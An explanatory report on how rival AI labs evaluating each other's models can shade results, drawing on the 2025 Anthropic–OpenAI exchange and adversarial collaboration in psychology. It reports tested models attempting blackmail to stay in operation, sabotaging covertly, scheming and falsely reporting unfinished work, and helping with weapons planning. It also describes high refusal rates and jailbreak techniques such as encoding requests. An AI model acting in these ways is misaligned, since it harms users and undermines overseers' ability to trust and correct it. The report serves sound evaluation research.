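# Designing reciprocal evaluations so that rival AI labs cannot shade the results

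## What reciprocal evaluation is and where its results can be shaded

In a reciprocal evaluation, two AI developers test each other's models and report the results. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. The safety tests check whether a model will help with a fraud, invent facts, deceive its user or ignore its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing American companies, carried out such an exchange in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that each company ran its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. This report calls the developer that runs a test the evaluating lab and the developer that built the model the evaluated lab. Each company takes both roles over a whole exchange, so each reports on a competitor that is also reporting on it.

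Developers also test their own models, and outside bodies test them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company assessing itself has inside access but a conflict of interest, while an outside assessor may have no such conflict but see too little to judge the risk. A rival lab falls somewhere between the two. Its staff build similar models, it has its own test suites, and it takes no fee from the lab it evaluates, but it sells to the same customers.

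*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Evaluators must also have the means to run and repeat tests, and be able to keep doing so over time. By that standard, a reciprocal evaluation is at best partly independent. The evaluating lab has the means, but the evaluated lab supplies the model, can decline a second round, and is preparing its own report at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects third-party assessments to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement expertise. A competitor can offer plenty of expertise but much less independence. Reciprocal evaluation also differs from the use of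 embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working with a company under special access terms. Researchers complained about OpenAI's version of that arrangement in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The parts of a safety evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model will leak a bank customer's data. It writes a task in which the model plays a bank's assistant that can see account records, and a simulated caller tries to talk it into reading out another customer's balance. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, calls one attempt at the task a trial, the complete record of what the model wrote and did a transcript, and the logic that scores the attempt a grader. A person can grade the attempt, or a few lines of code can search the transcript for the balance. Often the grader is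 an auto-grader, which is a program, usually a language model, that scores another model's answers.

Before the run, the testers set how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, how long it may reason, which tools it has and which safeguards stay on. They also choose a harness, the software that gives the model its task, operates its tools and keeps track of earlier steps. These choices, together with the wording of the prompts and the effort the testers put in, make up the elicitation, the attempt to bring out what a model can or will do.

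A model that refuses the caller once may comply the next time, so testers run several trials of each task. Answers vary even with the randomness setting at zero, according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union. One cause is the way a provider batches incoming requests. The testers then reduce the scores to a summary number, such as the share of trials in which the model disclosed the balance.

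### Bending a result without falsifying it

A lab shades a result when it gives readers an impression that a disinterested tester would not have given them, without falsifying data or miscalculating. It can cherry-pick, choosing tests, settings or analyses because they favour one side. It can disclose selectively, publishing some results and withholding others depending on how they look. Even if it publishes everything, it can use strategic framing, describing accurate results so that readers draw a conclusion the data do not support.

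Evaluators can shade results through researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices in a study that can each change its result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) measured how far such choices can move a finding about language models. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, a human bias in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls a person's estimate towards it. The test used 2,430 specifications, which varied the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the specification, a researcher could conclude that language models anchor much as people do, that they do not anchor at all, or that they anchor in reverse. Each additional configuration takes seconds to run and costs pennies, and published papers usually don't mention the ones a researcher tried and abandoned. The simulation shows how much these choices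 can change a result, but it doesn't measure how often researchers exploit them.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) models deliberate p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the wanted answer. The imagined researcher does not alter the dataset and only searches for a model configuration that appears to support the desired claim. Neither task contains a real effect, so any support the researcher finds comes from the search.

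### Lab A and Lab B

Lab A and Lab B are two invented developers that compete for the same business customers. Each has one model, Model A and Model B, and they have agreed to test each other's. They can choose from twelve candidate tests, six from each lab's in-house collection. Every test produces a failure rate, the share of trials in which the model shows the behavior described, so a low rate is good for the lab that built the model.

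| Lab A's candidates | Lab B's candidates |
|---|---|
| 1. Reveals a password in its instructions | 7. Helps to plan a fraud |
| 2. Obeys a user against the operator's rules | 8. Agrees with a user who is plainly wrong |
| 3. Gives in to a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat safeguards) | 9. Resists being switched off |
| 4. Invents facts | 10. Secretly does a task badly |
| 5. Reports unfinished work as finished | 11. Cheats on a programming test |
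| 6. Leaks a bank customer's data | 12. Encourages a user's delusion |

Each lab has run its own six evaluations on its own model many times and has trained the model to do better on them. Neither lab has run the other's six. They have not yet agreed on how many of the twelve to use, on what terms, or what to publish.

### Where shading can enter, stage by stage

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides an evaluation into choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Two rival labs evaluating each other need a finer division, because they also have to negotiate access, publication and any further round. They choose the tests, grant access, run the tests, grade the answers, analyse the scores, describe them, publish them and, some months later, repeat the exercise.

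When the labs choose tests, Lab A can press for its own six, knowing that Model A has practiced on them and Model B has not. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a safety system for AI agents, notes that when the same people develop a system and its benchmark, the benchmark implicitly encodes the system's strengths. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, observed that inventors of machine-learning algorithms likewise have a motive to pick datasets that suit the new method. They warned that the bias can be large when few datasets are reported, which is a concern here because twelve tests is a small number and the labs may well run fewer.

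The evaluated lab controls access to its models. Lab B can choose to offer Model B only through its public product, where separate filters stop many dangerous requests before they reach the model. Lab A's jailbreak test then measures the model and the filters together, which lowers the failure rate. This isn't dishonest if the report mentions the filters, and NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. Lab B can also keep its unreleased models out of the exchange. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the restriction to public models as a potential shortfall of the 2025 exercise.

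When running the tests, Lab A's engineers can give Model B the instructions and tools that they know from long practice suit Model A, and truthfully report that both models ran under identical conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cautions that a standardised harness can understate what a model can do. The budget also affects results. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills cited in the playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range.

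A lab can shade a run without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that most were higher than the same model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. Developers may simply have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development. A lab evaluating a rival's model could bias the result in the opposite direction by stopping at the first prompt that produces a striking failure.

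Lab A can also shade the results more subtly, through grading. Its auto-grader will make mistakes about both models. Suppose the staff reread every transcript in which the grader marked Model A as failing, correct the wrong verdicts, and leave Model B's verdicts alone. Each correction is right, but the comparison is unfair because only Model A's score benefits. Review of this kind can change a result a great deal. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first put GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 after reviewers discounted successes that the model obtained through shortcuts.

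A lab can also shade results when it analyses them. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in a number of attempts from the chance that it succeeds every time. The two are the same for one attempt, but by the tenth, the first approaches 100% while the second falls towards zero. Similarly, in a safety test, Lab A can count a task as failed if the model misbehaves in any of ten trials, or it can average over the trials. If it sees both results before choosing which to report, it has cherry-picked, even if it applies the same rule to both models.

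The written description can mislead even when every number is correct. The questions in test 4 are deliberately obscure, and Model B declines most of them. "Model B refuses the majority of factual questions" is accurate for test 4, but most readers will think it describes everyday use.

Lab A might shade the results at publication by writing up only the six of its nine tests that suit it. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders who rely on public information can rarely tell whether negative findings "were softened or withheld". Withholding can also be legitimate. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, applies the phrase "selective disclosure" to keeping back sensitive details, such as data on biological hazards, that could help an attacker. Withholding an item is shading if the lab would have published it had the score come out the other way.

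A lab can shade a second round of evaluations by choosing when it happens. Lab A can propose repeating the tests in the week after it releases an improved Model A, when Lab B's next model is still a month away, so that Lab A's new model is compared with Lab B's old one. Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, which gives Lab A a respectable reason to ask for a rerun whenever one suits it.

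### Harshness and mutual leniency

In most of these examples, Lab A makes Model B look worse, and the commercial motive for that is obvious. The opposite bias is mutual leniency, in which both labs go easy on each other. The two labs' reports on each other appear at about the same time, and each lab decides whether the other gets access again. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Whittaker, describe the pressure on researchers who depend on industry infrastructure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. In an exchange, both labs are under that pressure. They can be lenient at the same stages by agreeing on easy tests, leaving the filters on, and grading generously. Weak elicitation can also be lenient, because in a test of dangerous skills it makes the rival's model look safer than it is.

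A remedy for harshness may do nothing about leniency, or make it worse, and the reverse is also true, because the two biases harm different people. If Lab A is too harsh, Lab B has the expertise and the motive to protest. If both labs are lenient, neither objects, and the harm falls on customers, regulators and the public, who have not seen the transcripts. Letting the evaluated lab review the report before publication therefore helps against harshness, but it also gives two lenient labs a chance to trade deletions. Excluding the evaluated lab from the drafting removes that chance but leaves a harsh evaluator unchecked. For audits by outside bodies, Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. Such influence is harder to prevent when the evaluator is waiting for a report from the company it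 has tested.

A lab can also be biased in different directions on different flaws. Lab A could be harsh about Model B's tendency to flatter, which customers notice, and lenient about a flaw that both models share and that might lead to regulation of both companies.

### Three designs from other sciences

Some other fields use adversarial collaboration to deal with investigators who want a particular answer. People who expect opposite results design a study together, often with a neutral arbiter whom both sides accept. The arbiter settles disputes over design and may run the analysis. Lab B would be unlikely to agree to a test it thought was rigged against it, so joint design mainly guards against harshness. To guard against leniency, the labs would need an arbiter who depends on neither of them.

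Preregistration is a time-stamped record of hypotheses, methods and analysis made before the data exist. It lets readers separate confirmatory analyses, planned before researchers saw the data, from exploratory ones, chosen afterwards. NAAIMES already calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, and extends it to reviewing and approving draft reports of results before the evaluator starts setting up the model for testing. However, two labs that prefer easy tests can preregister those as readily as hard ones.

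A registered report goes further, because a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before the researchers collect any data. Since the journal has committed itself before seeing the results, the researchers have less to gain from favorable ones. AI developers tend to publish their evaluations on their own websites, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, so in an exchange between two labs, a third party would have to promise to publish the results.

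## The 2025 exchange of tests between Anthropic and OpenAI

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic titled its report *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI used nearly the same title. Alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. The companies ran the tests in June and July, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report.

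OpenAI tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared their scores with those of four of its own models that powered ChatGPT at the time: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four. Both o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models could run with reasoning on or off, and OpenAI usually left it on.

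OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public API, the interface outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because they would have interrupted the tests. The tested models therefore had weaker safeguards than ordinary customers would have had. OpenAI does not list which safeguards each company relaxed, so outsiders cannot tell whether both relaxed them equally.

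OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each lab knows its own models better and has better access to them. Its report nevertheless ranks the six models on test after test. According to VentureBeat, the companies believed the exchange would help businesses choose models that suited them.

| OpenAI's test | What the model had to do | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Password Protection | Keep a password in its instructions secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
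| Phrase Protection | The same, under harder attacks | Claude level with o3 and o4-mini or slightly ahead |
| System–user conflict | Keep to the operator's rules while a user pushes against them | Claude slightly ahead of o3, further ahead of the rest |
| StrongREJECT v2 | Refuse harmful requests in disguise | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 well behind |
| Tutor | Coach a pupil in mathematics without giving the answer away | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning strong, Opus 4 with reasoning far behind Sonnet 4 |
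| Person Hallucinations | State facts about real people, or decline | Claude made very few errors and refused very often |
| SimpleQA No Browse | Answer short factual questions from memory, or decline | The same pattern, more pronounced |
| Scheming | Finish a task under pressure without cheating or lying | o3 and Sonnet 4 best, o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning weaker |

### Refusals and wrong answers

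A model hallucinates when it presents an invention as fact. In OpenAI's two hallucination tests, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions. In the SimpleQA test, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each declined about a third of the history questions, but they declined 62% and 81% of the music questions, respectively. The OpenAI models nearly always tried to answer, so they gave more right answers and many more wrong ones. None of the models could search the web, and OpenAI noted that the questions were almost trivial for current models with browsing switched on.

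It is not obvious who did better. In SimpleQA the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. OpenAI's earlier safety documentation for o3 gives an accuracy of 49% and a hallucination rate of 51% on SimpleQA, which leaves no room for refusals. Suppose a second model refuses 70 questions in 100 and splits the other 30 evenly between right and wrong. It makes 15 false statements to o3's 51, which looks like a clear win. It also gives only 15 right answers to o3's 49, which looks like a clear loss. Counting only the questions that each model tried to answer, they are practically tied. (The 70 and the even split are round figures for illustration, not scores from the exchange.)

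OpenAI published enough for a careful reader to work this out, and it acknowledged that its own reasoning models hallucinated more. But it begins its summary of the findings with Claude's "extremely high rate of refusals", says this limits the models' usefulness, and recommends that the problem get specific attention in future Claude models. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI says it considers a refusal preferable to a wrong answer. By that standard, it could equally have begun with Claude's low error rate. This is a mild case of strategic framing, since the contrary facts appear nearby.

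Anthropic also tested for refusals and found that OpenAI's o3 refused inappropriately most often, in about 4% of some extreme edge cases, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI had asked obscure factual questions, while Anthropic used unusual requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. Each lab could therefore truthfully report that the other's model refused too much, even if neither had chosen its test for that purpose.

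### Jailbreaks and a grader that misread Claude

StrongREJECT v2, OpenAI's main jailbreak test, starts from 60 requests in areas that OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI tried each request in roughly 20 versions, for instance by translating it, encoding it or burying it in distracting instructions. An auto-grader scored how harmful each answer was. The published measure, Goodness@0.1, covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts.

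On that measure the two Claude models came slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then reread a large selection of the failures and concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader misjudged some of every model's answers, but Claude's more often, typically when a model redirected a request to something harmless instead of refusing it bluntly. In one example, a landlord who wants to keep out families, old people and disabled people asks what to tell applicants instead of saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing but failed Opus 4, which set out lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told the landlord to apply them to everyone.

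A measure based on the worst tenth of answers magnifies such mistakes. Sixty requests in 20 versions make about 1,200 attempts, so the worst tenth is about 120. If the grader wrongly gives 30 safe answers its top score for harm, they are only 2.5% of all attempts but a quarter of the worst tenth, assuming that tenth is taken from the whole pool.

OpenAI deserves credit for looking for errors and disclosing what it found. It added in its summary that Claude performed about as well as o3 in one scenario once it had allowed for the errors. But it did not give a corrected score or an error rate for each model in the text of the report, and the jailbreak summary still begins with Claude doing less well. Anyone who quotes the published score without the commentary will report a difference that OpenAI itself mostly disbelieved.

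Some of the remaining failures are debatable. The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests recast as questions about history. When OpenAI asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, both models listed tactics such as segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, and explained why people should study them. OpenAI presented this as a representative failure, though much of the answer could appear in a school textbook. By comparison, o4-mini answered a similar question about the past with detailed advice on deceiving a restaurant inspector. OpenAI had chosen the 60 requests to probe its own policies, so a Claude model that behaved as Anthropic intended could still fail wherever Anthropic's policies permit more.

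### Tests built against OpenAI's own models

Several of OpenAI's tests had the opposite bias, against its own models. For the system–user conflict test, people had searched for conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude scored higher than o3, which OpenAI said was expected because the examples targeted its own models. SimpleQA likewise uses questions written to be difficult for ChatGPT.

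A test made from a lab's own collection of prompts can favor either side's model, depending on how the lab built the test and how much it has since trained its model on it. Suppose Model A and Model B each give in to one persuasive prompt in ten, but mostly to different ones. If Lab A builds a test from the prompts that defeat Model A, Model A fails nearly every item and Model B fails about one in ten, although neither model is weaker in general. If Lab A then trains Model A on those prompts until it fails only one in fifty, Model B looks five times worse. OpenAI disclosed how it had built the tests concerned, but not how far it had trained its models against them.

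The scheming tests raise the same difficulty. OpenAI uses "scheming" to mean deceptive behaviour such as lying, underperforming on purpose or reaching a target by illegitimate means. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that specialises in such tests, had built 13 simulated tasks that put an agent under pressure to misbehave. In one, the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that the tool would produce a much better outcome. In another, it receives an impossible programming job and may falsely report that it has finished. OpenAI checked whether the model misbehaved and whether it lied about it afterwards.

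OpenAI ran each of the 13 tasks 100 times per model, or 1,300 runs in all, and averaged each model's scheming rates over the tasks. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that the averages were below 25% for every model. These averages can hide large differences between tasks. A model that schemes every time in two tasks and never in the other 11 averages about 15%, the same as a model that schemes 15% of the time in all 13. OpenAI noticed this problem and also reported the number of tasks in which each model stayed at zero, below 5% and below 50%.

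OpenAI had developed almost all the tasks against its smaller reasoning models, chiefly o3-mini, an earlier model that was not part of the exchange, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. The weaknesses that testers find in o3-mini may be common to both companies' models, in which case the comparison was fair. Alternatively, the tasks may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Tasks developed in the same way against a Claude model would help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI's report doesn't include any.

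OpenAI also left its developer-message tests out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent, which lowered its own models' scores. A developer message carries instructions from the business that builds on the model, and OpenAI's GPT models accept it in addition to the system message that Claude also accepts. In the tutor test, adding the developer message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Leaving it out makes the conditions more alike, but it removes a protection that OpenAI's customers can use. OpenAI mentioned the higher scores in its commentary, so readers can see how much the choice affected the results.

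### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic focused on how models behave in long, strange or stressful situations. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists abuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation among the subjects of the exchange. Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users and praising them whether or not they are right.

According to the summary of its report, Anthropic tested the models in three ways. The broadest method used agents based on Claude to produce thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Staff also wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny medical care. Finally, an investigating agent ran 50 audits of each model, each about 100 turns long, and chose what to pursue.

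Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it examined. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and plans for terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Some models, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, at first resisted a user's delusions but later endorsed them. All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

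In a set of sabotage tests called SHADE-Arena, a model tries to carry out a hidden harmful task without detection. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this mainly to Claude's greater general skill as an agent, and found that o4-mini was relatively effective after adjusting for differences in skill. The adjustment may well be right, but it also replaces a result unflattering to Anthropic with one unflattering to OpenAI. Readers would have more reason to trust it if Anthropic had committed to it before seeing the scores.

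Anthropic acknowledged that its methods might have favoured Claude in several ways. It relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the transcripts. Most of its harnesses exchanged plain text with the model in a way that departed from OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have hurt the performance of OpenAI's reasoning models. Some tests also depended on prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply), which OpenAI's API did not offer to outsiders.

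These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A handicap for reasoning models makes o3's good result more convincing, since o3 did better than Opus 4 despite it. The same handicap leaves some doubt about o4-mini's result. It explains little of the poor results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, although bias in Claude's scoring could still have made their results look worse.

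### Choices that neither lab fixed in advance

Neither OpenAI's report nor the summary of Anthropic's report mentions a registered plan or an arbiter. Apollo Research helped OpenAI design the scheming tasks, but as OpenAI's partner, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it settled disputes between the labs or checked their analyses. OpenAI's report introduces one transcript as Sonnet 4's but labels it Opus 4's, an error that an outside checker might have caught.

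OpenAI had little room to design tests that would make Claude look bad, because it used existing in-house tests with minimal adjustments and already published results from several of them when it released new models. Anthropic had more room, since it built many of its scenarios by hand or had a model generate them. Neither lab is on record as listing the tests it considered or saying whether it published results from every test it ran, so readers cannot rule out selective disclosure.

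Without a plan, it is also hard to judge the lessons each lab drew. OpenAI described the strength of reasoning models as one of the consistent themes of the exercise, and went on to promote its new model, GPT-5, as bringing the benefits of reasoning to all users. The theme fits the main jailbreak test well but fits other tests badly. In the tutor test, Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on. In the test about real people, GPT-4o, which does not reason, did best of all. On scheming, OpenAI found no consistent pattern either way. OpenAI made this generalisation after the tests, and it was commercially convenient. Readers could treat it as a finding if OpenAI had predicted beforehand that reasoning would help and named the tests that would count.

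OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, after the testing, and its report on Claude mentions the new model at least seven times, usually to say that it improves on a weakness found in the older ones. The exchange did not test GPT-5, so these claims rest on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI does not mention Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released since the tests. Anthropic drew attention to that model itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Each company therefore presented results for its rival's superseded model while telling readers about a better one of its own. The updates were accurate and useful to customers, but neither lab had tested the other's newer model on the same terms.

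### Publication on the same day

Anthropic and OpenAI released their results simultaneously, so neither could publish first and leave the other to respond in public. They kept to this plan even though Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted.

OpenAI's report has a passage on what the company learned from Anthropic's testing of its models, so OpenAI must have seen at least some of Anthropic's results before the reports came out. That gave it a chance to correct mistakes. It could also have softened its own report or asked for changes in Anthropic's, though there is no evidence that it did either. A lab could have ruled this out by giving its completed results to a third party before reading the other's.

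Both labs published findings that hurt them commercially. OpenAI reported that Claude was best at resolving conflicts between operators and users, and Anthropic ranked o3 above its own Opus 4. Neither lab seems to have been trying to make its rival look bad with these results, but alone they don't rule out mutual leniency, which would also produce reports that praise the competitor. Anthropic's findings on misuse are evidence against leniency, because help with biological weapons is about as damaging a result as a lab can publish about a competitor. Anthropic also released evaluation materials so that people outside the two companies could try some of the tests.

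Both labs published extensive caveats, including that the scenarios were artificial. OpenAI added that some models had realized they were being tested, which may have changed their behavior. Such warnings do not always reach the public. In March 2026, a widely shared post on X, which IBTimes UK reproduced, said that "the AI you use every day" had helped plan terrorist attacks and had attempted blackmail. The tests had used contrived situations, weakened safeguards and models from mid-2025.

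### A second exchange that fell through

OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wanted the practice to spread, as Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But by early December 2026, no second exchange had become public, either between these two companies or with another lab. Anthropic's index of alignment research, which runs to July 2026, lists only the 2025 exchange.

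In September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, that the two companies had come close to an agreement on another round of tests. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language brief on that article, earlier in the year the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract for a series of tests to look for vulnerabilities and dangers. Each side would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data.

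Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage and then quietly fell through, and saw its failure as evidence of a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One failed negotiation is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since the same two companies had completed a voluntary exchange a year earlier. Still, a binding contract would have been an improvement if it had specified beforehand which tests to run and what to publish. But if the promise about data covered transcripts, nobody could have gone back later to check the grading.

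Developers also test competitors' models without an exchange. In October 2025 Anthropic released a study that put more than 300,000 queries to models from four companies, including its own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described sabotage, help with fraud and other failures in models from several developers. Two of its five authors work at Anthropic and one at the UK government's AI Security Institute. One-sided studies need no agreement with a rival, so a rival cannot stop them by refusing to negotiate. But the rival has no part in the design and does not publish a report of its own alongside.

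By autumn 2026 the companies were working on other arrangements. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was developing safety measures with Anthropic and Google. The three planned a joint standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI and Anthropic were also expanding their work with outside evaluators, though Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that people questioned the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

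## Designing a test with an opponent: the record of adversarial collaboration

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the tests it ran on the other's models. In an adversarial collaboration, the two companies would have designed the tests together and written down what each expected to find. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method as an alternative to the usual academic dispute, in which one side publishes a critique, the other replies and the first answers the reply. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he called these disputes "angry science". He said that critics caricature their opponent's position, refute its weakest argument and claim to have destroyed the whole position.

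Kahneman also thought that even researchers who hide nothing bias their experiments, because they intuitively pick designs likely to support their view. An opponent pushes for experiments that could contradict it. Lab A's staff may sincerely regard their own six tests as the important ones, but Lab B has an incentive to look for tests they missed.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented adversarial collaboration as a new method and published a protocol for it. In an *Erratum* (2001) four months later, they acknowledged that the psychologist Edwin Locke had told them the method was good but not new. Locke had taken part in a similar project with two "antagonists" in the 1980s. Researchers have since used the method in economics, the study of consciousness and a forecasting project on the risks of AI, but psychologists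 have the longest record with it.

### From a disagreement to a joint paper

The two sides begin by stating what they disagree about, which is often less than they thought. Blohm, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Collaborations*, drew lessons from 15 teams of opponents that a neuroscience conference had brought together. Many teams found that they disagreed partly because they used the same word in different senses, and for some the controversy largely disappeared. The two labs in the 2025 exchange could have benefited from discussing what "refusal" meant, since their tests counted different kinds.

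In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026) give a template for disputes that experiments cannot readily settle. They wrote it after two linked projects in which each examined a theory the other had developed. The critic first writes the strongest version of the theory, and its advocate checks it for mistakes. The critic then drafts objections, and the advocate checks them for misunderstandings before answering them from the theory's published resources. They repeat this until the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument saves the theory, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revision.

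Two labs could borrow the supervised part. Before Lab A tests Model B, its engineers could write down which instructions, tools and reasoning settings they think suit Model B best, and Lab B could correct them. The labs should not borrow the template's rule that a collaboration yields a publishable result only if it goes well beyond the existing literature. That rule is reasonable in philosophy, but customers reading a safety evaluation also need to know when two models behaved as expected, and a lab could use the rule to dismiss an unwelcome result as not new enough to publish.

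Next, the opponents look for a test on which their predictions differ. Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist who leads the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, asks both sides to commit to "conditions of falsifiability". Each side must accept that the study could come out either way and say which result would lead it to modify its view, at least slightly (Berger, 2022, *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*).

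Suppose Lab A believes that Model A protects bank customers' data better than Model B because it has learned to check who is calling. Lab B believes that Model A has only learned the prompts in test 6, which Lab A used to train it. Under either explanation, Model A would do better on the existing prompts, so running test 6 again would not show which lab is right. Each lab therefore writes 100 new prompts, and neither model is trained on them. Lab A predicts that Model A will keep its lead on the new prompts, and Lab B predicts that the lead will disappear.

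If the two sides disagree deeply or work in very different ways, Mellers and colleagues advise them to ask a trusted colleague to arbitrate, coordinate the work and collect the data. The two sides then agree on the details of a first study. If they dispute an unpublished result, the study should include a replication that both accept. Lab A's private scores for Model A on test 6 are such a result, since Lab B has never seen how Lab A produced them.

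Before anyone collects data, each side records what it expects and how it would interpret a result that went against it. The arbiter keeps the record, so nobody can later dispute what they predicted. Kahneman had learned why this matters through a series of experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect, and took turns designing tests that the other accepted as fair. Whenever a result went against one of them, that person explained it away, in Treisman's case within minutes. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people find it much easier to alter a theory slightly to fit a known result than to foresee how the theory could survive that result.

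In the example, Model A's lead might disappear on the new prompts, and Lab A might then object that Lab B's prompts sounded nothing like real callers. The objection could be correct, but it would be more credible if Lab A had made it while the prompts were still in draft.

Mellers and colleagues ask both sides to agree in advance that the first study will be inconclusive and that each side may then propose one more experiment. The arbiter controls the data throughout and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating, provided the article explains what happened. Everyone works to deadlines, because delay tends to cause conflict. The opponents sign a single article, in which the arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. If the opponents still disagree, each adds a comment of a length fixed beforehand.

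### Disputes that turned on details of method

Locke's earlier project, published in 1988, concerned goals at work. Gary Latham argued that helping to set a goal made little difference to people's commitment or performance, and Miriam Erez disagreed. According to SIOP's *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from a society of organisational psychologists, earlier studies supported each of them. They systematically reviewed each other's studies and ran a series of experiments with Locke as mediator. They traced much of the conflict to the instructions. Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the assigned goal, whereas Erez's had stated it curtly. Neither researcher had found this difference alone, though it lay in their own wording. Lab A and Lab B could easily get opposite results for the same reason if each wrote its own instructions for the models.

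The dispute between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig was also about wording. In a well-known experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Some psychologists held that the error would disappear if researchers asked about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky had still found it when separate groups judged the two descriptions. Hertwig replied that "and" is ambiguous. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean both groups combined. He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active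 in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the error would persist.

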